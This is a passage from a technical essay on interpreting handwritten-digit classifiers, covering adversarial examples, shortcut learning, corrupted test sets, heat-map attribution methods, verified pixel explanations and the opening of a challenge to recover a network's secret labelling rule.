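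The sparsity findings probably don't apply to this tiny network at all. Keeping the strongest 7.8 percent of its 30 neurons would leave two, and two neurons that are each either on or off can distinguish only four of the ten digits. Most answers must therefore depend on several neurons together, so Nanda's point about combinations is relevant even here.

The V shape suggests a different way to look at a digit network's neurons. Jenna Burrell looked for bars, ovals and diagonals in the weight pictures and didn't find them, but a neuron might respond to something we can describe that isn't a part of any digit. Cammarata often asks himself how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns. For a digit neuron, the answer might be "more ink to the left of the centre than to the right".

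Anyone with a home computer could check such a description. The textbook network has 30 hidden neurons, so there would be 60 sets of images, two for each neuron: those that give it its highest values and those that give it its lowest. One person would describe each set, and another would use the description to predict the neuron's value on images neither had seen. Switching the neuron off would then show which digits the network misclassifies without it. The predictions would have to be more accurate than those from a simpler description, such as "high for 0 and 6", because a neuron that only follows the label would reveal little about how the network uses the ink to identify a digit.

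## Does the classifier use the same evidence as a human reader?

People can learn what evidence a network uses without reading its weights, by changing the pictures and checking how it classifies them. If a change leaves a 7 easy for people to read but makes the network classify it as a 3, the network depended on something that people did not.

Such a disagreement may mean that the network is defective and its answer comes from an accident of its weights. It may also mean that the network uses patterns that help to predict the digit but that people ignore or can't see. The difference matters because engineers can try to repair a defect, but more training on the same kind of pictures would only reinforce a useful pattern.

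### Pictures with no digit in them

Other classifiers also confidently label random noise as digits, as 3Blue1Brown's network does when it calls noise a 5. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave 10,000 noise images to several MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. A maxout network, whose hidden neurons each output the largest of several weighted sums, made this error on 98.35 percent of the images, with an average probability of 92.8 percent. It labelled 45.3 percent of these images 5 and none of them 8. A linear classifier made the error on 59.8 percent of the noise images.

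A softmax over the ten digits has no output for "not a digit". The network could still give each digit a probability of 10 percent, but training only on digits always rewards a higher probability for one of them.

Confidence also tends to grow with distance from the training pictures. In a linear classifier without biases, tripling every pixel value triples the gaps between the logits, so a gap of 2 between two digits (odds of about 7 to 1) becomes a gap of 6 (odds of about 400 to 1). The noise in this experiment included values below 0 and above 1. Its straight-line distance from a blank image was about 28 units, compared with 10 for a digit with 100 fully inked pixels.

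Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on noise. Its error rate on new noise of the same kind fell to zero, and it read digits no worse than before. But they could still fool it by adjusting the noise slightly towards one of the digits. The network had learned to reject one kind of non-digit, and nobody can supply examples of every kind. These results are a good reason to distrust a network's probabilities on unfamiliar images, but they reveal little about the evidence it uses to recognise a real 7.

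### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and found one for every picture they tried. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the typical change was about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink). Random noise of strength 0.1 caused no errors on the same pictures.

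A linear classifier shows why a chosen change is so much more harmful than a random one. Let $w_i$ be the weight from pixel $i$ to 7 minus its weight to 3, so that a positive total favours 7. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. The total then falls by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{784} |w_i|$$

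If the weights have an average size of 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, each pixel contributes only 0.005, but together they lower the total by 3.92. A lead of 3 for the 7 becomes a deficit of 0.92, and its probability against the 3 drops from 95 to 28 percent. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the total typically moves by only about 0.14. (MNIST pixels are nearly all blank or full, so an attacker who has to stay between 0 and 1 can move each of them in only one direction. That roughly halves the effect.)

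Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99 percent. People could still read the digits, and the pattern of changes did not resemble any difference between a 3 and a 7.

The same method works on networks with hidden layers. An attacker uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss changes with each pixel instead of each weight, and moves every pixel in the harmful direction:

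$$x_i' = x_i + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon$ again at 0.25, the maxout network misread 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. That can't be literally true of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions, and that networks are less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The sum still explains how small changes accumulate, but it describes a deep network only roughly.

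### What a robust network still gets wrong

The usual defence is adversarial training, which alters the training pictures to make the network misclassify them, then trains it on the altered versions. Aleksander Madry and colleagues used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) to train an MNIST network that stayed more than 89 percent accurate under their strongest attacks.

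Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked that network in other ways. One attack tried to change as few pixels as possible, by any amount. They compared it with an ordinary network, and with one that first rounds every pixel to blank or full ink:

| Network | Accuracy on normal digits | Accuracy when every pixel may change by 0.3 | Median number of pixels needed to change the answer |
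|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 99.1% | 0% | 9 |
| Convolutional with rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 11 |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 88% | 4 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 8% | 22 |
| Analysis by synthesis with rounding | 99.0% | 77% | 36 |

Rounding pixel values alone provides much of the protection, because a blank pixel raised to 0.3 still rounds to blank. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned a similar method, which depends on MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels and has little to do with strokes. This method doesn't help when an attacker completely changes a few pixels, and the network did worse than an ordinary one against that attack. The network also gave unrecognisable images a probability above 90 percent of being a 1.

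Schott and colleagues' own classifier, analysis by synthesis, has a separate model for each digit, trained to draw that digit. It searches each model for the drawing closest to the image and chooses the digit with the best match. The altered images that fooled it often looked to people like something between two digits. This is the best sign in these experiments that a classifier uses evidence people would recognise. But without rounding, the classifier was only 8 percent accurate when every pixel could change by up to 0.3.

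Digit classifiers are still vulnerable to small adversarial changes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested networks on photographs of house numbers. When each pixel could change by about 0.03, an ordinary network was 4.0 percent accurate and an adversarially trained one was 63.2 percent accurate. At about 0.06, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 15.9 percent. Robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST because it is a simple dataset. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that networks trained on MNIST generally resisted attacks better than the same designs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

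### A colour that predicts the label

A network can use the wrong evidence without being attacked. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training pictures but not elsewhere. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues built one into MNIST for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their Colored MNIST has only two labels, one for the digits 0 to 4 and the other for 5 to 9. They reversed a random quarter of the labels, so even a classifier that recognized every digit by its shape would score only 75 percent.

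They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80 percent of one group of training pictures and 90 percent of another, but in only 10 percent of the test pictures. An ordinary network was 87.4 percent accurate on the training pictures and 17.1 percent accurate on the test pictures. A network given the pictures in grey scored 73.0 percent on the same test.

A classifier that used only colour would be right 85 percent of the time in training. No rule that combined colour with shape could do better on new pictures of the same kind, because colour would be more likely to be right whenever the two disagreed. The network scored 2.4 points higher in training, probably because it memorised some of the reversed labels. Held-out pictures with the original colouring would not have exposed its reliance on colour, so test accuracy alone can miss this problem.

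Colored MNIST supports the second explanation. Colour was the better evidence in the pictures the network learned from, so relying on it wasn't a malfunction. But those pictures contained a hint that colour was unreliable, since its accuracy differed between the two groups while shape's accuracy stayed at 75 percent. Arjovsky and colleagues used a training method that favours evidence equally reliable in every group, and this raised test accuracy to 66.9 percent.

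The method does not always work. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested it on a different coloured MNIST and found it no better than ordinary training, although removing the colour worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) made colour reliable and shape unreliable instead, and the method's failures were clearer. Removing colour is easy for someone who already knows that colour is the shortcut, but nobody has a list of the shortcuts in ordinary MNIST.

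### Blur, fog and shifted digits

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) made 15 altered copies of the MNIST test set, using changes such as blur, fog and rotation. They chose the strength of each change so that people could still read the digits, which they checked by looking at the images. The accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network dropped from 99.22 percent on the original digits to an average of 90.7 percent on the altered ones. Most of its mistakes were on images that people find easy.

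| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Analysis by synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Shifted | 56.3% | 53.8% | 50.2% |
| Outlines only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 62.8% |
| Inverted stripe down the middle | 91.5% | 62.5% | 24.4% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 52.1% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 93.5% | 82.5% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 94.0% | 93.9% | 90.6% |
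| Brighter | 97.3% | 44.6% | 98.1% |

Shifting did by far the most damage to the ordinary network. Although the network has convolutional filters, it is sensitive to shifts because the fully connected layers after the filters have separate weights for each remaining position. MNIST's digits are centred, so those layers get little training on other positions.

The adversarially trained network's poor result on brighter images fits the rounding trick. Brightening an MNIST image raises the values of its blank pixels, so a network that treats every value above about 0.5 as ink would register ink almost everywhere. Another adversarially trained network scored only 10.4 percent, about chance. Analysis by synthesis made more human-looking mistakes under attack, but it did badly with stripes and fog, so it didn't read digits like a human in general.

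Mu and Gilmer also trained the ordinary network on altered digits. When they included all 31 types of alteration on their original list, average accuracy rose to 98.0 percent. When they left one type out and tested on it, accuracy averaged 91.7 percent, compared with 90.4 percent without the extra training. The effect varied widely by type. Training on the other alterations raised accuracy on shifted digits to 87.4 percent but lowered it on striped ones from 91.5 to 75.4 percent.

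MNIST-C doesn't include any new handwriting, the kind of change that made the NIST competitors fail when they moved from census workers' digits to students'. It is hard to tell whether a network fails this way because it learned real regularities of the census workers' writing or because its response to an unfamiliar style is as arbitrary as its response to noise.

### Defects or unfamiliar evidence?

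The best-known argument for the second explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and $f(x)$ measures some pattern in the image. The pattern is useful but "non-robust" if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

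where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and $\delta$ is any sufficiently small change. In other words, the pattern usually goes with the correct label, but an attacker can reverse it. Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny alterations to each CIFAR-10 photograph until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the photograph with that answer. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. But a new network trained on it classified 63.3 percent of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In a harder version, all photographs of a given class received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible objects would lead to wrong answers on the test. The new network still scored 43.7 percent. The alterations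 must have contained information that also helps classify unaltered photographs.

Some of that information may have been visible in principle. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculates that faint traces of robust features can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy in the version with random labels. This weakens the first result more than the second, because in the second the original object's much stronger robust features favour the wrong label.

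Other adversarial examples are plain defects. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for image changes that would fool one CIFAR-10 network without fooling ten others. These changes fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time. A standard attack fooled the new network 52.1 percent of the time. A network trained on the relabelled pictures learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and replied that they had never meant to claim that useful features cause every adversarial example.

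Crawford and colleagues estimate how common each type is by checking whether an altered image also changes the answers of four other networks trained from different random starts. For house numbers, when pixels could change by up to 0.012, about 35 percent of the successful attacks on an ordinary network had little effect on the others. When the limit was 0.06, the share fell to about 1 percent. Small changes are therefore more likely to exploit one network's quirks, while larger ones mostly exploit patterns that several networks have learned.

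A linear digit classifier can have both problems at once. Its weights for pixels that were blank in every training picture are still random, so an attacker who adds ink there exploits an accident. Weights nearer the centre reflect where people put ink, even if no one would describe a 7 that way. Szegedy and colleagues found signs of shared patterns in MNIST when they trained two networks on separate halves of the training set. Adversarial examples made for one network, with the changes enlarged to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, fooled the other 43 percent of the time, while random noise of the same strength caused errors on only 2.7 percent of images.

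*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) gives a reason for caution about the relabelling experiment. Wallace used an MNIST network to label pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8", and trained a new network only on those pictures. The new network read 91 percent of MNIST digits correctly, which shows that nonsensical labels can carry over much of what a network has learned without any adversarial changes. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this agrees with their view, since the first network must have learned useful features that it passed on to the second. But the clothing experiment doesn't show whether people would recognise those features.

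Superposition might be a further cause. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks that had to represent more classes than they had hidden neurons. The attacks closely followed directions that the researchers had predicted from the overlap between the classes. They present this as one sufficient cause, and a linear digit classifier has adversarial examples without any hidden neurons to overload. (For bilinear networks, researchers can even build misleading masks from the weights.)

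### Digits that people misread too

People and networks have trouble with some of the same digits. 3Blue1Brown shows several of its network's mistakes and finds them forgivable because the digits are hard to read. Some of the 82 digits that LeNet-5 misread were also ambiguous to people. People misread 1.5 percent of the NIST students' digits. If they misread LeNet-5's test digits at the same rate, and their mistakes were unrelated to the network's, they would misread only about one of the 82. Finding several ambiguous digits therefore suggests that people and the network use some of the same evidence, although people may still read an ambiguous digit correctly.

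People can also partly anticipate a network's answers to adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given each image and did much better than chance. The images were not handwritten digits, though, and guessing a computer's answer is different from seeing the image that way. For digits, a more direct test would be to have several people and a network read the same difficult images, then count how often they give the same wrong answer. Shared mistakes, such as all of them reading a smudged 4 as a 9, would be better evidence of shared grounds than different mistakes on the same image.

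## Can a heat map show why an image was called a 7?

Adversarial attacks and altered test sets show what a classifier depends on across many pictures. But someone whose cheque the bank has misread wants to know which parts of that one picture led to the wrong digit. The usual answer is a heat map, which colours each pixel by how much it supposedly mattered for that decision. Different methods of computing the colours can give very different maps for the same digit and network.

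### Five ways to score a pixel

The simplest heat map shows the gradient, $\partial z/\partial x_i$, where $z$ is the logit of the digit in question and $x_i$ is the intensity of pixel $i$. The gradient measures how fast the logit would rise if the pixel had slightly more ink. Another heat map, gradient times input, multiplies this rate by the pixel's intensity to give $x_i\,\partial z/\partial x_i$.

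Integrated gradients compares the picture with a baseline $\bar x$, usually a blank image:

$$(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In effect, a program fades the digit in from the baseline and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change to get the pixel's score. The scores add up to the difference between the picture's logit and the baseline's.

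Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. It divides the logit among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share in the same way until it reaches the pixels. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, study a version in which neuron $j$ receives

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k}+\gamma w_{j'k}^{+})}\,R_k$$

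Here $a_j$ is the neuron's value, $w_{jk}$ is its weight to neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $w_{jk}^{+}$ is that weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A larger $\gamma$ gives more of the credit to positive contributions.

In occlusion, a program replaces one pixel, for example with the color of blank paper, runs the network again and records how far the logit falls. This requires no formula for the network's internal computations.

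In a linear classifier, pixel $i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the logit. Gradient times input, occlusion with blank paper, and integrated gradients with a blank baseline all give this product. So does layer-wise relevance propagation, if $\gamma$ and the bias are 0. The gradient alone gives $w_i$, so its heat map is the same for every image.

With hidden layers, the methods no longer agree. Suppose part of a network gives a 7 one point if the picture has a top bar, a corner or both. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the ink in the bar and the corner, two layers can compute this score as

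$$1-\max(0,\;1-x_1-x_2)$$

For a 7 with both parts fully inked, the gradient is 0 for each part because slightly more or less ink doesn't change the score. Gradient times input is therefore also 0. Occlusion gives 0 too, because either part alone keeps the score at 1. Integrated gradients gives each part 0.5, because the score rises to 1 during the first half of the fade from blank to full ink and then stays there. These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things, and only integrated gradients shows that the score came from the ink.

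### A 3 that could have been an 8

An 8 has nearly all the ink of a 3, plus strokes on the left that close the loops. Suppose a linear classifier tells them apart using 20 pixels on the left. Full ink in each of these pixels lowers the score for 3 relative to 8 by 0.4 points, the effects of the shared ink cancel out, and the bias favours 3 by 4 points. An image of a 3 leaves the 20 pixels blank, so 3 stays ahead by 4 points. An image of an 8 fills them, which shifts the scores by 8 points and puts 8 ahead by 4.

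The classifier calls the picture a 3 because the left side is blank, but gradient times input gives each of the 20 pixels there a score of 0 because their intensity is 0. The scores for the shared ink also add up to 0. The 3's entire lead comes from the bias, which does not appear in the heat map. In effect, the classifier answers "3" unless there is ink on the left, and the heat map can't show that condition.

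Integrated gradients with a blank baseline has the same problem. With a fully inked baseline, each blank pixel on the left would get a score of 0.4, for a total of 8. Occlusion also works if it reverses each pixel instead of blanking it. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses reversal on MNIST because deleting a background pixel often changes nothing.

Shifting the numbers a program uses to store a picture can change the heat map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues on manipulating these maps. Suppose an engineer stores blank paper as −1 and full ink as 0, and changes the bias from 4 to −4 to compensate. The classifier still gives every picture the same scores. But gradient times input now gives 0 to the ink of the 3 and 0.4 to each blank pixel on the left, so the map highlights the gap instead of the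 digit. The gradient stays the same, and so does integrated gradients if the engineer also changes the baseline to −1.

### Explanations that name what is absent

*Why* questions often have an unspoken alternative, and according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), most authors who study explanation think they always do. "Why a 3 and not an 8?" is mainly about the left side of the picture, while "Why a 3 and not a 5?" is partly about the top. A single heat map for "3" doesn't distinguish between these questions.

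Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, designed a method that looks for both present and absent evidence. A "pertinent positive" is a minimal part of the existing ink that is enough by itself for the network to give the same answer. A "pertinent negative" is a minimal amount of new ink that would change the answer. The terms come from medicine, where doctors also use absent symptoms in diagnosis. A patient with a cough and fever but no chills or sputum, for example, probably has flu rather than pneumonia. For one 3 from the MNIST dataset, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have changed the answer to 5. Layer-wise relevance propagation did not highlight this line. Neither did LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one picture.

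To find a pertinent negative, a program searches for added ink $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\,f(x+\delta)+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\eta\,\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term, $f$, is the original digit's score minus the highest score among the other digits, but it can't fall below a set minimum. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network that has learned to reproduce digits, to penalise results that don't look like handwriting.

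Without the last term, the search would be very similar to an adversarial attack that can only add ink. It might return a scatter of faint dots that changes the network's answer but means little to a person. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual, a changed input that gets a different answer. This makes the explanation easy to check, since anyone can add the line and run the network again. But the line is only one of many possible changes, and the search looks for the nearest other digit, whichever that is. Someone who wants to know why the digit isn't an 8 would have to set 8 as the target.

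### Random weights and shuffled labels

A heat map that outlines a digit looks convincing because people expect the digit to matter. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it was more than 95 percent accurate on the training set. It could reach that accuracy only by memorising the labels, and it classified new digits no better than chance.

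The gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced maps that did not change when the weights became random. On an MNIST 0, it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence after the model was trained on shuffled labels. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the 0 was still plainly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for real explanations.

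MNIST's blank background makes this especially likely. Multiplying each pixel of a handwritten 0 by a random number gives zero wherever the background is blank and usually a nonzero value wherever there is ink, so the digit remains visible even though no network was used.

Later papers tried to repair the methods or questioned the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input. When a network was trained on random labels, the usual map still showed a 3, but the modified one did not. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test results depend on the data. It used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation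 passed. This is a good defence of using the maps to find which object a network uses, but it helps less with MNIST, where each picture contains only one object.

Passing the original tests may not mean much either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change only because it has become noisier. At best, the tests can rule out a method that ignores the network, but they can't confirm that a map is right, because nobody has the correct map to compare it with.

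### What a pixel's score does not imply

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large group of methods, a positive score doesn't imply that more ink in that place would raise the logit, and a score of 0 doesn't imply that the pixel is irrelevant. People often make both inferences. The group includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a pixel's effect over many combinations of the other pixels.

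These methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference from the baseline. They are also linear in a particular sense: if the logit is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's score depends only on its own function. The theorem considers two possible behaviours of a network near the pixel's current value, such as a rising logit and a falling one. Suppose that someone tries to tell them apart from the pixel's score, and is right with a probability of at least $p$ for every network of the first kind and $q$ for every network of the second. Then

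$$p+q\le 1$$

Tossing a coin does equally well, with $p=q=0.5$.

The proof relies on the baseline, as a one-pixel example shows. Suppose the pixel has an intensity of 0.8 and two networks both give a logit of 0 for blank paper and 1 for the actual pixel. The first network's logit rises steadily with intensity, while the second's rises to 1.2 at an intensity of 0.6 and then falls back to 1. Integrated gradients gives the pixel a score of 1 in both cases, but slightly more ink would raise the first logit and lower the second.

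The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, though in practice these may have to be very small. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on real data and changed single features by up to a tenth of their range. On images, every method they tried, including the gradient, performed close to random guessing. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on many altered inputs. For an MNIST digit, trying 20 intensities for each pixel takes 15,680 runs. This is easy for a small network, but it only tests changes to one pixel at a time.

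A defender of integrated gradients could reply that the theorem applies the wrong test, because the method divides up a difference between two pictures and does not forecast what more ink would do. That is fair, but many users want the forecast. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a different remedy, which is to score whole groups of features. It argues that this can work, while scoring features one at a time fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. In the example of the bar and the corner, the pair would get the full point, so nobody would have to decide how to split it.

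### Pixels that guarantee the answer

Formal explanations replace scores with a proof. A program looks for a set of pixels $A$ such that, if those pixels stay fixed, no permitted change to the others can alter the answer:

$$x'_i=x_i \text{ for } i\in A,\quad |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for } i\notin A \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{same digit}$$

VeriX starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them one by one. At each step, a verifier, a program that proves facts about networks, checks whether the answer could change if this pixel and all the pixels released so far each varied by up to $\varepsilon$. If the answer can't change, VeriX releases the pixel. Otherwise the pixel stays fixed, and the verifier supplies an altered picture that gets a different answer.

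Wu and colleagues found that the set for a 2 contained blank background pixels as well as ink. They suggest that the blank pixels on the left and in the middle help to rule out a 0 or a 3. For a 1, they could mark which pixels ruled out an 8, a 5 and a 2. The method can therefore identify blank pixels that matter, which gradient times input misses.

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, VeriX's sets averaged 180.6 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds each to compute. When the program checked pixels in a random order, the sets averaged 294.2 pixels, so the result depends on the order used. Removing any single pixel from a finished set breaks the guarantee, but a different, smaller set may exist.

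Newer tools save time by releasing pixels in batches. The batches need care because changing two pixels together can alter the answer even when changing either one alone does not. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which reduced the average time for one convolutional network from 439 to 42 seconds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports a 41 percent saving on MNIST from a different technique. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses quick estimates of the network's outputs to release many pixels at once, then finishes with VeriX+. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents FaVeX, which reuses work from earlier checks.

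| Tool | MNIST network | Permitted change per pixel | Average pixels in the set | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ | Convolutional | 0.05 | 100.8 | 42 s |
| FAME with VeriX+ | Convolutional | 0.05 | 113.5 | 34 s |
| FaVeX | Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 0.1 | 70.9 | 21 s |
| FaVeX | Three-layer convolutional | 0.25 | 254.7 | 613 s |
| FaVeX | Seven-layer convolutional | 0.25 | 456.7 | 4,447 s |

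The table doesn't rank the tools, because the networks and computers differ. On FAME's own network, FAME gives 113.5 pixels and VeriX+ alone gives 159.8. The main difficulty is clearest in the last row, where the set covers more than half the picture and so explains very little. De Palma and colleagues therefore divide that set into about 207 pixels for which the verifier found a change of answer and about 249 for which it ran out of time. On one digit, the first group pointed to a change that people could recognise.

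A small $\varepsilon$ also weakens the guarantee. At 0.05, the proof covers a blank pixel outside the set turning faintly grey, but not a pen stroke there. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 would cover the stroke but makes the computation much harder. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VeriX failed at that setting on most image tasks when the layers had 200 neurons each. The paper's own method gives logical formulas instead of sets of pixels, and the formulas can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) found that VeriX's running time rises steeply with image size, because it needs one check per pixel.

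Suppose a linear classifier gives 7 a lead of 3 points, every weight has a size of 0.05, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1 in either direction. Each released pixel can reduce the lead by up to 0.005, so a program can release 599 of the 784 pixels and must keep the other 185 fixed. Any 185 will do, even ones in the corners. The size of the set therefore depends on how close the picture is to getting another answer, and the choice of pixels may be arbitrary.

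Wu and colleagues compared VeriX+ sets for right and wrong answers. The sets averaged 177 pixels when a network read the digit correctly and 399 when it did not. In a sample where half the answers were wrong, a simple classifier that used the size of the set and the network's confidence told right from wrong 82 percent of the time. The size of a formal explanation can therefore help flag likely errors, even when nobody can make sense of its pixels.

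### Measuring the quality of a map

No correct map is available for comparison, so researchers look for properties that a good map should have. A common test, pixel-flipping, removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and records the network's output. The faster the output falls, the better the map. On MNIST this test has the same weakness as occlusion, because "removing" a pixel means making it black, which doesn't change a pixel that is already blank.

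Maess and colleagues separate two properties, stability and sensitivity to the target. A stable map isn't full of noise from irrelevant details of the network. A sensitive one changes when the question changes from "why a 3?" to "why an 8?". To measure both, they make a map for each of the ten digits from the same picture, scale each map to add up to 1, and put them side by side in a table $R$. The singular values of this table, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_{10}$, measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A small $\sigma_1$ indicates stability. If all the others are 0, the ten maps are copies of a single map. The combined score is

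$$\frac{1}{\sigma_1}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots+\sigma_{10}^2}$$

Making a heat map more stable tends to make it less sensitive. A uniform grey map is perfectly stable but useless, while the raw gradient of a deep network is sensitive but noisy. In layer-wise relevance propagation, increasing $\gamma$ makes the map more stable, and Maess and colleagues expect intermediate values to work best. They tested this on an 11-layer MNIST network and a larger network for photographs, and found that pixel-flipping and other popular measures only partly capture the trade-off.

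However, a high score doesn't mean that the map reflects what the network does. Suppose a method always highlighted ten separate patches of equal size, one for each digit, regardless of the picture or the network's weights. Its ten singular values would all be equal, and it would get the highest possible score, $\sqrt{10}$. A test with random weights would reveal the problem, so the measures work better together than alone.

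Boumazouza and colleagues judge formal explanations only by size, because the proof already guarantees that the set of pixels is sufficient for the classifier's answer. But a hundred scattered pixels can be harder to understand than two hundred in the shape of a stroke. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether either set helps them judge the answer.

### What the bright pixels have in common

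One network could classify the digits in Colored MNIST by colour and another by shape. Because colour and shape belong to the same ink, even a perfect heat map with one value per pixel would highlight the digit in both cases. It would correctly show where the evidence is, but not which property of the ink the network used.

A heat map can fail to show a relationship between pixels. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when two pixels match and −1 when they differ. If both are inked, the output is 1, the same as for blank paper. A complete method gives pixels scores that add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. With blank paper as the baseline, the two scores must add up to 0, and if the method treats the pixels alike, each gets 0, even though changing either one would flip the output to −1.

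For the customer with the misread cheque, a map may still be enough. If it highlights a smudge, the bank can erase the smudge from the image and run the network again. If it highlights the bar of a 7, someone can shorten, tilt or move the bar and see which change affects the network's answer. But the map can't show whether the network found the bar as a separate stroke or compared the whole picture with a stencil. People have to examine the weights to find that out.

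## Can the whole procedure be recovered from the weights?

A heat map can show where the evidence is, but to learn what a network does with that evidence, someone has to work out its procedure. Their answer is hard to check because nobody knows the correct procedure for a network trained on ordinary digit labels. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, avoided this problem by first making up a secret rule that divides MNIST images into two groups. Casper then trained a small convolutional network on the resulting labels, published it, and challenged other researchers to find the rule and explain how the network applied it (*Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*).

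### A network with a secret rule

Casper's rule compares each image with one handwritten 1 from MNIST. The distance between the two images is the sum of their differences in ink at each pixel. Images at a small or large distance get one label, here called "yes", and images at a medium distance get the other, "no". An image is far away if it has a lot of ink where the 1 has none, as a wide 0 does. Such an image resembles the negative of the 1, in which ink and blank paper are swapped.

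Let $c_i$ be the ink in pixel $i$ of the 1 and $x_i$ the ink in the image. If every pixel of the 1 is either blank or fully inked, as most MNIST pixels are, the distance is

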